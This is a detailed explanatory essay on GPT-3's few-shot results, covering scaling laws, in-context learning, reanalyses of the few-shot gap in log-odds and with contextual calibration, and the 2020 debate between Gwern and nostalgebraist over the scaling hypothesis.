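# GPT-3's few-shot results as evidence for the scaling hypothesis and for latent abilities

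## What GPT-3 was and how it was tested

GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in May 2020, is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It has 175 billion adjustable numbers, about ten times as many as the largest comparable network before it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it could translate, answer trivia questions and add three-digit numbers without being trained specifically for those tasks, and that it often did better when given a few worked examples first. Larger models tended to benefit more from the examples. Over the following year, writers concerned with AI safety argued about what these results meant. Some thought they showed that enlarging such networks might be enough to make them generally intelligent, or that the networks might have abilities that nobody had yet found the right words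 to bring out.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A GPT-3 token averages about 0.7 of an English word. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lapata's University of Edinburgh lecture, *Scaling, Prompting and Few-Shot Learning*, uses the example "ICML 2021 is hosted" (ICML is a machine-learning conference). The most likely next tokens are "online" (0.20), "virtually" (0.12) and "by" (0.08). To produce text, a program picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

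These probabilities depend on the network's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Training starts from random weights. The network processes a passage, and an algorithm nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. After billions of tokens, the predictions become good. Nobody labels the text, even to mark which parts are translations or sums.

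The loss measures the model's error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of test text. A token given a probability of 0.20 has a loss of 1.6 nats, one given 0.05 has a loss of 3.0, and one given 1 has a loss of 0.

Four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on scale. Nearly all of them worked at OpenAI, and several, Kaplan included, went on to co-write the GPT-3 paper. They trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of data, and the computation spent on training. For the number of parameters N, when neither data nor training time runs short,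 their fit is

```
L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
```

Doubling the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponents for data and computation are 0.095 and 0.050, so doubling each cuts the loss by about 6 and 3 percent, respectively. These gains are small, and each further gain requires another doubling. The finding was useful because the trends held over many orders of magnitude and hardly depended on whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide. Someone planning a larger model could therefore forecast its loss before training it.

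For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.3 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten for the right token. For 175 billion parameters, it gives 1.6 nats, or one in five. According to the formula, then, making the model more than 100 times larger doubles the typical probability of the right token. These values assume unlimited data, which GPT-3 did not have.

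The line has to bend somewhere, because no model can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues later added a constant term to the formula to represent the loss of an ideal model, as *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) recounts. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the power laws hold, and noted that without one it is hard to know when to trust them. They also found that two of their formulas contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.) They left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on tasks that people care about.

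### A larger GPT-2

GPT-3 was partly an attempt to find that out. Apart from its size, it has nearly the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. Both are transformers, networks of stacked layers that use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when processing each token. In GPT-3, some of the attention covers only nearby tokens, which saves computation.

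Brown and colleagues trained eight models with this design, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually means the largest. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model is between 1.7 and 2.8 times the size of the one before, but the last is more than 13 times the size of its predecessor. Some of the paper's graphs rise sharply across this final gap, with no intermediate model to show how performance changed within it.

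All eight models were trained on 300 billion tokens and had a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most text a model can take into account at once. Filtered web pages made up about 60 percent of the training mix, and the rest was pages linked from Reddit, books, and English Wikipedia. Because the web contains many test questions and their answers, the team tried to remove these before training. A bug in the filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much, so the team estimated the effect on the results afterwards and withheld or flagged the scores they considered doubtful.

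The largest model took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days to train, by Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. This is just below the point where the older formulas were expected to break down. The loss was still close to the power law's prediction, with at most a slight departure over two further orders of magnitude of computation.

### One question, three prompts

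In 2020, researchers usually got a language model to do a particular task by fine-tuning it, which meant updating its weights through further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. This worked well, but every new task needed its own dataset, and a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples could pick up shortcuts that failed elsewhere. Brown and colleagues pointed out that people can usually do a new language task after a brief instruction or a couple of demonstrations.

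They therefore put the task into the prompt, the text that the model continues. Suppose the question is how to say "cheese" in French. As a zero-shot prompt, with an instruction and no worked example, it could look like this:

```
Translate English to French:
cheese =>
```

A one-shot prompt adds a single solved case:

```
Translate English to French:
bread => pain
cheese =>
```

A few-shot prompt adds several:

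```
Translate English to French:
bread => pain
apple => pomme
butter => beurre
cheese =>
```

In each case the model predicts what comes next, and the correct continuation is "fromage". The three prompts above don't change the model's weights, and it retains nothing from one prompt when it processes the next. Fine-tuning would use the same kind of word pairs to change the weights. The network would process "bread => pain", an algorithm would adjust the weights, and this would repeat for thousands of pairs before the altered network received "cheese =>" on its own.

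K is the number of worked examples. It was typically between 10 and 100, because that is how many fit into 2,048 tokens, or about 1,400 words. The word-unscrambling tests used 100, and the tests in SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, used 32. For each test question, the team drew K examples at random, usually from the task's training set. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where the data allowed it, the team tried several values of K on a separate set of questions and used the best one for the final test.

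Scoring depended on the task. For a sum, the model had to generate the exact answer. For multiple choice, the team compared the probabilities the model gave each option. Lapata's lecture gives an example of using next-token prediction to classify text. The prompt contains one film review labelled "negative", another labelled "positive", and a third that reads only "Amazing". The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.88 as the next token and "negative" a probability of 0.10.

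The settings are harder to compare than the cheese example suggests, because a zero-shot prompt was not always the few-shot prompt with the examples removed. In translation, the zero-shot prompt asked for the translation of a sentence, while the one-shot and few-shot prompts just put an equals sign after the sentence, so a difference in score can come from the wording as well as from the examples. Brown and colleagues also conceded that zero-shot tests are sometimes "unfairly hard", because an instruction alone may not make clear what form the answer should take. They give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which would leave a person unsure what to put in the columns.

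OpenAI did not fine-tune GPT-3 in this work. The fine-tuned systems that the paper compares it with are other, smaller models, so the comparison cannot show how GPT-3 would have done with fine-tuning.

### Learning or recognising

Brown and colleagues called what happens inside such a prompt "in-context learning" and treated it as the inner of two loops in "meta-learning", or learning to learn. The outer loop is training, which changes the model's weights and gives it a broad set of skills and patterns. In the inner loop, the model applies these to the task in a single text, with its weights fixed.

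The inner loop, which nobody designed, probably arose from the training text, where the same small task sometimes recurs many times in a row, as in a bilingual glossary or a page of exercises. A network that can use the first few entries to predict the later ones will have a lower loss.

The model could use the examples in its prompt in two ways. If it already acquired French during training, three pairs of words can hardly teach it any more French; they can only show that a French translation is wanted. If the examples followed the rules of a newly invented cipher, the model would have to work out something new from the prompt. The word "learning" suggests the second case, but Brown and colleagues write in the paper's first footnote that their terms are meant "to remain agnostic" on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch when it meets the prompt or recognises patterns from its training.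 A good few-shot score is compatible with both, and much of the later dispute is about which description is better.

### The people who argued over it

The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020, without a blog post from OpenAI. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist who had experimented a good deal with GPT-2, recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that the paper met with "much scoffing" about the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains. He had taken the opposite view in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which became the best-known statement of the case for scale.

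Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who worked in machine learning and ran a GPT-2 chatbot on Tumblr, posted a critique there within days of the paper. He called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2" and found the few-shot results unimpressive and hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about forecasting AI, was among those who replied in the comments; he thought the paper had confirmed a familiar but untested prediction about scale. In July, Andy Jones (2020), a machine-learning researcher in London, argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that large companies could already afford a model a hundred times bigger.

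At first, readers had only the paper and its samples. On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) announced an API, a service through which outside programs could send text to models of the GPT-3 family and receive a continuation. Users could "program" it by showing it a few examples of what they wanted. This surprised nostalgebraist, who had assumed that nobody meant few-shot prompting as a practical technique. People had to apply for access to the private trial, and OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of requests by late September. Gwern was given access, and his essay relies on samples from his own sessions with the model as well as on the published graphs.

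## The gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores

The few-shot gap is a model's few-shot score minus its zero-shot score on the same task. On a trivia test, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 answered 41.8 percent of the questions correctly with no worked examples in the prompt and 57.5 percent with 64, a gap of 15.7 points. If the gap grows with model size, larger models may be better at using what is in the prompt. An appendix to the GPT-3 paper lists the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot scores of all eight models on every task, so readers can check how much the gap grows.

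### What Brown and colleagues reported

In one task that the team invented, the model receives a word with a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and has to return "succession". A graph in the paper's introduction plots accuracy on this task against the number of examples in the prompt, with and without a written instruction. Accuracy rises with the number of examples, and rises faster in larger models. With 100 examples, the 175-billion-parameter model restored 67.2 percent of the words and the 13-billion-parameter model 27.3 percent. With an instruction and no examples, they restored 8.3 and 0.9 percent.

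The instruction may explain part of this. Brown and colleagues used the same instruction, "Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word", for all five word puzzles. In the symbol task the letters are already in the right order, so the instruction describes a different puzzle. A single example raised the largest model's score from 8.3 to 45.4 percent, well over half of the total gain. But one example brought the 13-billion-parameter model's score only to 6.6 percent, so the examples must do more than clarify the instruction.

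A companion graph averages scores on 42 benchmarks. Few-shot scores rise more steeply with model size than zero-shot scores, but Brown and colleagues warn that the average "should not be seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". They write in the text that the gap "often grows with model capacity", "perhaps suggesting" that larger models are better at learning from context. The claim is stronger in the graph's caption, which uses "demonstrating" instead of "perhaps suggesting".

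The appendix marks 41 tasks as scored by accuracy, one fewer than the graph covers. The mean gap over these 41 (not given in the paper) is 1.8 points for the 125-million-parameter model, 9.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 14.8 for the largest, so the gap does widen overall. But 15 of the 41 are arithmetic problems and word puzzles that the team made up, and they account for about four-fifths of the widening between the two largest models. Over the other 26 tasks, the mean gap goes from 2.7 to 7.4 and then to 9.0. Between the two largest models, the gap grew on 15 of those 26 tasks, shrank on 10 and stayed the same on one, so "often grows" is a fair description.

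### Scores at three sizes

The gap varies widely between tasks. TriviaQA, WebQuestions and Natural Questions are sets of factual questions that the model had to answer using only what it had learned in training. In LAMBADA, the model supplies the last word of a passage. In HellaSwag, it picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions. The table gives zero-shot and few-shot accuracy in percent.

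| Task | 125 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4.15 → 6.96 | 41.8 → 57.5 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
| WebQuestions | 1.77 → 5.46 | 8.22 → 33.5 | 14.4 → 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 0.64 → 1.72 | 7.84 → 21.0 | 14.6 → 29.9 |
| LAMBADA | 42.7 → 22.0 | 72.5 → 81.3 | 76.2 → 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | 33.7 → 33.5 | 70.9 → 71.3 | 78.9 → 79.3 |
| Symbol removal | 0.00 → 0.11 | 0.89 → 27.3 | 8.26 → 67.2 |

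WebQuestions and Natural Questions fit the claim best. Their gaps grow at each of the seven steps in model size, reaching 27.1 and 15.3 points with the largest model. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of the expected answers, may have differed from GPT-3's training data, so that examples helped it adapt. They offer a similar explanation for Natural Questions.

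On TriviaQA, the gap grows with model size from 2.8 points to 15.7 for the 13-billion model, then falls to 6.9 for the largest. The largest model's zero-shot score is 22.5 points above the 13-billion model's, while its few-shot score is only 13.7 points higher. It needed the examples less, and was not obviously worse at using them. A shrinking gap can therefore be a sign of a better model, and a growing one can mean that the zero-shot score is lagging behind.

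On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores grows from 4 points for the second-largest GPT-3 model to 17 for the largest. Much of that increase comes from a drop in the zero-shot score, from 66.2 to 60.5 percent.

On LAMBADA, examples cut the smallest model's accuracy by about half and raised the largest model's by 10 points. On HellaSwag, examples changed the score by no more than half a point at any model size, although the score itself more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest.

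### The same gaps in log-odds

Percentage points are an awkward unit for scores that start near zero. The gap in points between few-shot and zero-shot scores can grow just because the zero-shot score rises, even if examples help every model by the same factor. Tripling a score of 0.64 percent adds about 1.3 points, while tripling a score of 15 percent adds 30.

Log-odds are a common remedy. For a share p of correct answers, they are

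```
log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )
```

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds, or the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 73 percent has 1, 88 percent has 2, and 27 percent has −1. A gap of 1 means that the examples multiply the odds of a right answer by 2.7, whatever the zero-shot score. The largest model's score on Natural Questions rises from 14.6 percent zero-shot (log-odds −1.77) to 29.9 percent few-shot (−0.85), a gap of 0.91 when calculated from the unrounded log-odds. Brown and colleagues did not calculate these gaps; the figures below apply the formula to their published scores.

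| Few-shot gap in log-odds | 125 million | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| WebQuestions | 1.16 | 1.73 | 1.44 |
| Natural Questions | 1.00 | 1.14 | 0.91 |
| LAMBADA | −0.97 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HellaSwag | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Symbol removal | undefined | 3.73 | 3.12 |

Measured in odds, the Natural Questions gap hardly changes with model size, although it grew fourteenfold in percentage points. Adding examples to the prompt multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7 in the smallest model, 3.1 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 2.5 in the largest. On WebQuestions the factor rises from 3.2 to 5.6, then falls to 4.2. Even the gap on symbol removal, the paper's main example, is slightly smaller by this measure at 175 billion parameters than at 13 billion.

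This calculation makes the widening gap in points weaker evidence that larger models get more out of each set of examples. On the factual questions, it is about as accurate to say that examples improve the odds of a right answer by a broadly similar factor at all sizes. The few-shot scores still rise steeply with size, which matters to someone who wants right answers. The gap on LAMBADA also still changes sign, whether it is measured in points or odds.

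Log-odds aren't the only reasonable scale. The gap can also be measured as the share of a model's errors that the examples remove. On Natural Questions that share is 1 percent, then 14, then 18, so by this measure the gap does grow. A claim that the gap grows should therefore name the measure used. Log-odds are also unreliable near zero and undefined at exactly zero. The symbol task had 10,000 words, so a score of 0.05 percent means five correct answers, and a few lucky guesses would change the log-odds substantially.

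### Two failures

WiC tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Guessing, or always giving the same answer, would get about half the answers right, but all eight models scored 0.00 in the zero-shot setting, so the prompt or the scoring was probably at fault. With 32 examples, the largest model scored 55.3 percent on the development set and 49.4 percent, about chance, on the official test. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings, and none worked well.

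The gap on WiC is 55 points, larger than on any other accuracy task except symbol removal, but it reflects only the difference between a broken zero-shot test and few-shot answers at about chance level. The largest model's average over the eight SuperGLUE tasks, which include WiC, rises from 58.2 without examples to 73.2 with them, and WiC alone accounts for 6.9 of those 15 points. Without WiC, the SuperGLUE gap still grows with model size, from 3.7 to 7.1 to 9.2 points across the three sizes in the tables above.

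Reversed words are a clearer case of failure. The model is given "stcejbo" and has to return "objects". The largest model got 0.09 percent of the words right without examples and 0.44 percent with a hundred. Unclear wording cannot be the reason, because a hundred solved cases leave no doubt about what the task is. Brown and colleagues point out that all of their word puzzles require the model to break its tokens into smaller parts.

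### Prompts that differed in more than the examples

As with translation, the wording of the LAMBADA task changed between settings. In the zero-shot setting, the model received the passage as ordinary text, with no indication that the next word had to be the last one in the sentence. It therefore gave some probability to words that would continue the sentence. The prompts with examples marked the missing word with a blank and put the answer after an arrow.

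The one-shot prompts had the same blank and arrow, so comparing one example with fifteen holds the format fixed. The extra examples helped the larger models but not the smallest, which scored 22.0 percent either way. The 13-billion-parameter model rose from 69.0 to 81.3 percent and the largest from 72.5 to 86.4. A single example in the new format was not enough, as every model scored lower with it than with the plain passage.

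The same comparison gives mixed results for translation. From Romanian into English, the largest model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, was 19.9 without examples, 38.6 with one and 39.5 with 64. Nearly all of the gain came with the first example, but the wording of the prompt changed at that step too. From German into English, the scores were 27.2, 30.4 and 40.6. Most of that gain came after the first example, so a change of format can't account for every gain in translation.

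Even with matching wording, the answer format could still be unclear. A model that answers a factual question with a correct but rambling sentence gets no credit on a test that requires an exact match. Brown and colleagues did not measure this effect separately, but *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) did for recent models that take speech as input. Although the instructions spelled out the required format, Phi-4-Multimodal followed it in only 60 percent of its answers. With one example, it followed the format in 98.6 percent. The examples did not, however, teach the models the speech tasks themselves. If GPT-3 behaved at all similarly, part of the gap between its few-shot and zero-shot scores comes from formatting.

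Tuning K, the number of examples in the prompt, is a smaller worry. It uses more labelled questions than the prompt contains, so the score is a little better than a user with only K examples could count on. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Ethan Perez and colleagues noted that earlier work had often used large held-out sets to choose prompts and settings. They tried to choose with the given examples alone, using cross-validation and minimum description length. Cross-validation hides some of the examples and checks how well the model predicts them from the rest. Minimum description length favours the prompt under which the given answers take the least information to encode.

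Both methods did only slightly better than picking a prompt at random, and much worse than picking with held-out data. ADAPET, then one of the best few-shot methods, lost between 2 and 10 percent across eight tasks when its settings had to be chosen with these methods. This is a serious criticism of the label "few-shot", but tuning on held-out data probably explains little of GPT-3's gap, because trying a few values of K is a mild form of tuning and some of the gaps are 15 points or more.

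### How much of the gap was bias

The most damaging evidence about the gap came nine months after the GPT-3 paper, in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021). Zhao, Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-3 models of 2.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters through OpenAI's API and varied the prompt. In one experiment, they drew ten sets of four labelled film reviews to use as examples and tried each set in every possible order. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3 percent, near chance, to 93.4 percent, near the best results then known. Swapping the order in a two-example prompt lowered accuracy from 88.5 to 51.3 percent.

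Zhao and colleagues traced this to the model's biases towards answers that are frequent in the prompt, answers near the prompt's end, and words that are common in the training text. After three positive reviews and then one negative, the 2.7-billion-parameter model labelled nearly 90 percent of new reviews negative. With no examples, on a test with 14 equally common categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". Such biases can hide a model's ability to tell the cases apart, since it may rank the inputs correctly and still give almost all of them the same label.

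Their correction needs no further data. They replace the input with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each answer. With one of their prompts, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8 percent probability of being positive, where an unbiased model would give 50. They then divide the probability of each answer to a real question by its probability for the meaningless input. If a review scores 60 percent positive and 40 percent negative with that prompt, dividing gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the answer changes to negative.

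Zhao and colleagues call this procedure contextual calibration. It works with or without examples, so it can be used to measure how much of the few-shot gap disappears when the bias is removed. The next table gives the difference in accuracy between eight examples and none, in percentage points, calculated from their reported accuracies. Their eight-example scores are averages over five random sets of examples.

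| Gap from 0 to 8 examples | 2.7 billion, raw | 175 billion, raw | 2.7 billion, calibrated | 175 billion, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (news topics) | 6.1 | 35.2 | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 36.6 | 60.3 | 36.1 | 27.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | −3.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 | 19.5 |
| Mean of six classification sets | 6.9 | 25.9 | 11.7 | 15.2 |
| LAMA (recall of facts) | 28.5 | 40.3 | 19.8 | 33.5 |

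The mean gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores on the six classification sets grows by 19 points from the smaller model to the larger without calibration, but by only 3.5 points with it. On DBPedia, the uncalibrated zero-shot score fell from 36.0 percent for the smaller model to 22.0 percent for the larger, which would be strange if the scores reflected how well the models could tell the categories apart. With calibration, the score rose from 38.7 to 59.7 percent.

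On these six classification sets, most of the growth in the gap came from the larger model's biased zero-shot answers. The results vary a lot between sets, though, and may not hold for the 42 benchmarks in the GPT-3 paper. On LAMA, which asks for single facts such as where a person was born, the gap grows with size by about as much after calibration as before. Brown and colleagues had used a related correction on three of their own collections, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:" or "A:". The largest model's gaps are between −0.3 and 1.3 points on ARC and RACE, and 7.8 points on OpenBookQA. The small gaps on ARC and RACE fit the findings of Zhao and colleagues, but HellaSwag has no gap even without such a correction.

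### The gap in later models

Researchers have continued to measure the gap, mostly in instruction-tuned models. Among these, the weaker models often gain the most from examples. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning from general statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples raised the score of Llama 2 Chat 7B by 29 points, Claude 3 Haiku by 25 and an early version of GPT-4o by 16. They barely changed the scores of most of the best performers and lowered that of Claude 3 Opus by 7 points.

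Examples can lower the scores of models that reason at length before they answer. *Absurd World* (2026) tested models on problems that altered the rules of everyday life. DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved all of them without examples, and between 88 and 98 percent with examples, depending on the rules. On mathematics problems, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that well-made worked solutions sometimes beat a zero-shot prompt, as they did for Qwen2.5-72B, but that the zero-shot prompt was consistently strong. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) recommends zero-shot prompts as the more reliable way to measure reasoning, because step-by-step examples can make a strong model look much weaker than it is. In 2020 the usual worry was that zero-shot scores understated a model's ability. This has likely changed because tuned models seldom need examples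 to understand the task.

A model's size is a poor guide to whether examples will help it. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five tuned models on 200 articles from AGNews, the news-topic dataset that Zhao and colleagues had used, with zero to eight examples. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.53 to 0.86 with one example and fell back to 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion started at 0.91, dropped to 0.64 with two examples and recovered to 0.78 with eight. An error in the program that extracted the answers had at first made the larger model's results look even worse. All five models are well behind the best of late 2026. The sample of 200 articles is small, but drops of this size are too large to attribute to chance.

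Examples can raise or lower a model's score depending on how they are laid out. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 2,365 school science questions. Without examples, the model got 88 percent right. Two examples written as running text lowered the score to between 75 and 78 percent under three wordings of the instruction, and to 37 percent under a fourth. The same examples, laid out as a user's questions and an assistant's replies, raised the score to about 89.5 percent under all four wordings.

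The pattern Brown and colleagues described has not disappeared, however. *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (2025) compared prompts containing no examples with prompts containing two, across three families of multilingual models. In five of six classification comparisons the larger models gained more from the examples, and in four of six the examples hurt the smaller models, much as on LAMBADA in 2020. Results for generating text were mixed. The closest recent counterpart to the symbol-removal graph is in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025), which tests whether models can work out from examples how one string of zeros and ones turns into another. In the Qwen3 language models, accuracy rose with model size and roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of examples, with some dips in the smaller models. The 14-billion-parameter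 model got close to 35 percent with 128 examples. Evo2, a family of models trained on DNA instead of human language, passed 40 percent.

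## The scaling hypothesis and the case that GPT-3 supports it

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks become generally intelligent once they are large enough and trained on enough varied data with enough computation. A few researchers had believed this for decades. Gwern thought it resembled numerology when he first took an interest in AI in 2004. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he wrote "I was wrong and they were right", with GPT-3 as his main evidence.

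### Strong and weak forms

Under Gwern's strong form of the scaling hypothesis, once researchers have an architecture that works much the same way throughout, such as a transformer, they can "simply train ever larger" networks of that kind. More sophisticated behaviour will then appear without anyone designing it, because it is the easiest way for a large enough network to do well on everything in its data. Gwern compares this with the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

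Gwern attributes a weak form of the scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. On this view, general intelligence requires the right algorithms, which together would reproduce a mammalian brain module by module. Each module can be scaled up once someone has invented and tuned it. Computing power is mainly a tool for finding the algorithms. Both the label and this account of DeepMind's thinking are his own.

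Suppose someone trains a successor to GPT-3 with a thousand times the computation and changes nothing else. If the strong form of the hypothesis is right, the new model should gain general abilities that GPT-3 lacked. If the weak form is right, it should improve at tasks its design suits but still lack abilities such as long-term memory until someone invents a module for them. Larger models should score higher in either case, so higher scores can't show which form is right. An ability that nobody had built a module for is better evidence for the strong form, which is why in-context learning mattered so much to Gwern.

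### Why predicting text might require understanding it

The strong form needs an explanation of why a network trained only to predict the next piece of text would learn to reason. Gwern calls the usual explanation the pretraining thesis (pretraining is the first stage of training, on raw text). What people write depends on logic, cause and effect, and facts about the world, so a network that predicts it well enough has to capture those too. The network learns the easy patterns first, and after that it can lower its loss further only by learning the hard ones.

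*The Scaling Hypothesis* illustrates this with approximate losses in bits per character. Bits use base-2 logarithms, so one bit is the loss from predicting a fair coin flip.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How common each letter is |
| 3 to 4 | Words, spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
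| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genre; a few sentences at a time sound human |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human reader |

The later steps lower the loss only slightly, though they matter a lot to the content of the text. If one model guesses at random whether Janelle is "he" or "she" and another always gets it right, their average losses differ by less than 0.02 bits. Describing a character as alive and then, ten sentences later, as dead adds ten-thousandths of a bit or less to the average loss. Gwern concludes that the last fractions of a bit are the most valuable, because they depend most on what people call intelligence.

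Scale matters because a small network with little data can succeed by memorising. Gwern suggests that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need. But it could not store all the arithmetic on the internet, and with enough data and training, the simplest way to predict the sums is to add. He cites a similar pattern in the video game CoinRun, where agents trained on hundreds of levels learned each level individually, while agents trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen.

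Gwern had never found the pretraining thesis convincing. It seemed to him like a magic trick, or like algorithms that solve AI in theory but need a computer bigger than the universe. He accepted that a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, but doubted that training would ever reach that loss. The world might not contain enough text for the faint signal from reasoning to stand out. The loss might fall so slowly with size that the necessary network would be impossibly large. The architecture might be incapable of abstraction, or the network might keep absorbing facts and surface detail without learning anything deeper. GPT-3 convinced him that the approach "would've worked fine" all along, and had only needed more data and computation than anyone had been willing to risk.

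This conclusion was premature, at least about surface detail. Gwern asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicts text as well as a person. GPT-3's loss was about 1.73 nats per token, or 2.5 bits. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 0.6 bits per character, which is around the human figure, though the comparison is loose because the human estimates come from people guessing letters in other texts. Yet GPT-3 couldn't reverse the letters of a word even after a hundred examples. A model can match people's average by predicting names, dates and stock phrases better than any person while doing worse on text that requires reasoning, so matching that average doesn't show that it understands as well as a person.

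### The argument from GPT-3

Gwern does not number his premises, but his case comes to roughly this:

1. The loss kept falling as the scaling laws had predicted, up to 175 billion parameters.
2. In-context learning appeared, although nobody had designed it into the network.
3. It was much stronger in GPT-3 than in smaller models.
4. Nothing in the results showed that a limit was near.
5. So further scale will probably bring further general abilities.

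The loss did fall as predicted. This surprised Gwern, who had suspected from other large models that the curves were starting to bend, and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. But he overstated the fall. He says that GPT-3 "halved" GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter, though the two losses come from different test texts.

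Gwern projected that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would have a loss of about 1.24, nearly 30 percent lower than GPT-3's. He presented this as a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but with the units corrected it is slightly larger, which helps his argument. He said he didn't know what such a model would be able to do, and he knew of nobody who did.

Nobody designed in-context learning. Gwern quotes Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher whose team had been surprised by something similar in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. Botvinick said that if a system has memory and trains on a series of related tasks, learning to learn is "something that just happens". This supports the premise, but it also gives in-context learning a specific cause. Text is full of short runs of related tasks, so this ability was likely to appear.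 The same reasoning doesn't apply to an ability that rarely helps predict text, such as carrying out a plan over several weeks.

The evidence that in-context learning was stronger in larger models is mixed, because much of the widening in the few-shot gap comes from the choice of unit and, in some tests, from biased zero-shot answers. But Gwern did not rely mainly on these scores. He wrote that nothing in the raw results on LAMBADA or WinoGrande would have led anyone to expect the jokes and poems he had seen from GPT-3. His premise is therefore partly a judgement about the model's samples, and other experienced users of GPT-2 judged differently.

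The smooth trend up to GPT-3 is weak evidence about what the next thousandfold increase in scale would bring. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas start to give conflicting predictions at around a trillion parameters, only about six times GPT-3's size. Even if the loss keeps falling, the conclusion also depends on lower loss bringing new abilities, and much of the argument in May 2020 was about whether lower loss would do so.

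### The dispute of May 2020

In the comments under his critical post, nostalgebraist accepted that the loss had fallen smoothly, but he thought the few-shot scores looked very different. He sorted the curves in the GPT-3 paper's Appendix H into three groups. On many tasks, he thought the curve was mostly flat by 175 billion parameters, at a level well below what fine-tuned models achieved. These tasks included WiC, OpenBookQA, ANLI (questions that people wrote to fool a language model), a test of everyday physics, and most of the reading-comprehension tests. On others, such as BoolQ and CB, which asks whether a passage supports a claim, he found the curve too noisy to tell whether further scale would help a lot or not at all. He found the trend more encouraging on translation, on filling in missing words, and on the puzzles and sums that OpenAI had made up.

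nostalgebraist concluded that few-shot prompting did not look promising even for much larger models. He expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning, and that transformers would need a better way of getting at what they know if they were to play any role in general intelligence. He thought that GPT-2, at 1.5 billion parameters, already had a real if noisy understanding of language, and that fine-tuning brought it out well. The few-shot tests seemed to him a clumsy way to demonstrate something he saw every day. He also complained in the post that the SuperGLUE score rose with the first example and then stayed fairly flat, which did not look much like progressive learning.

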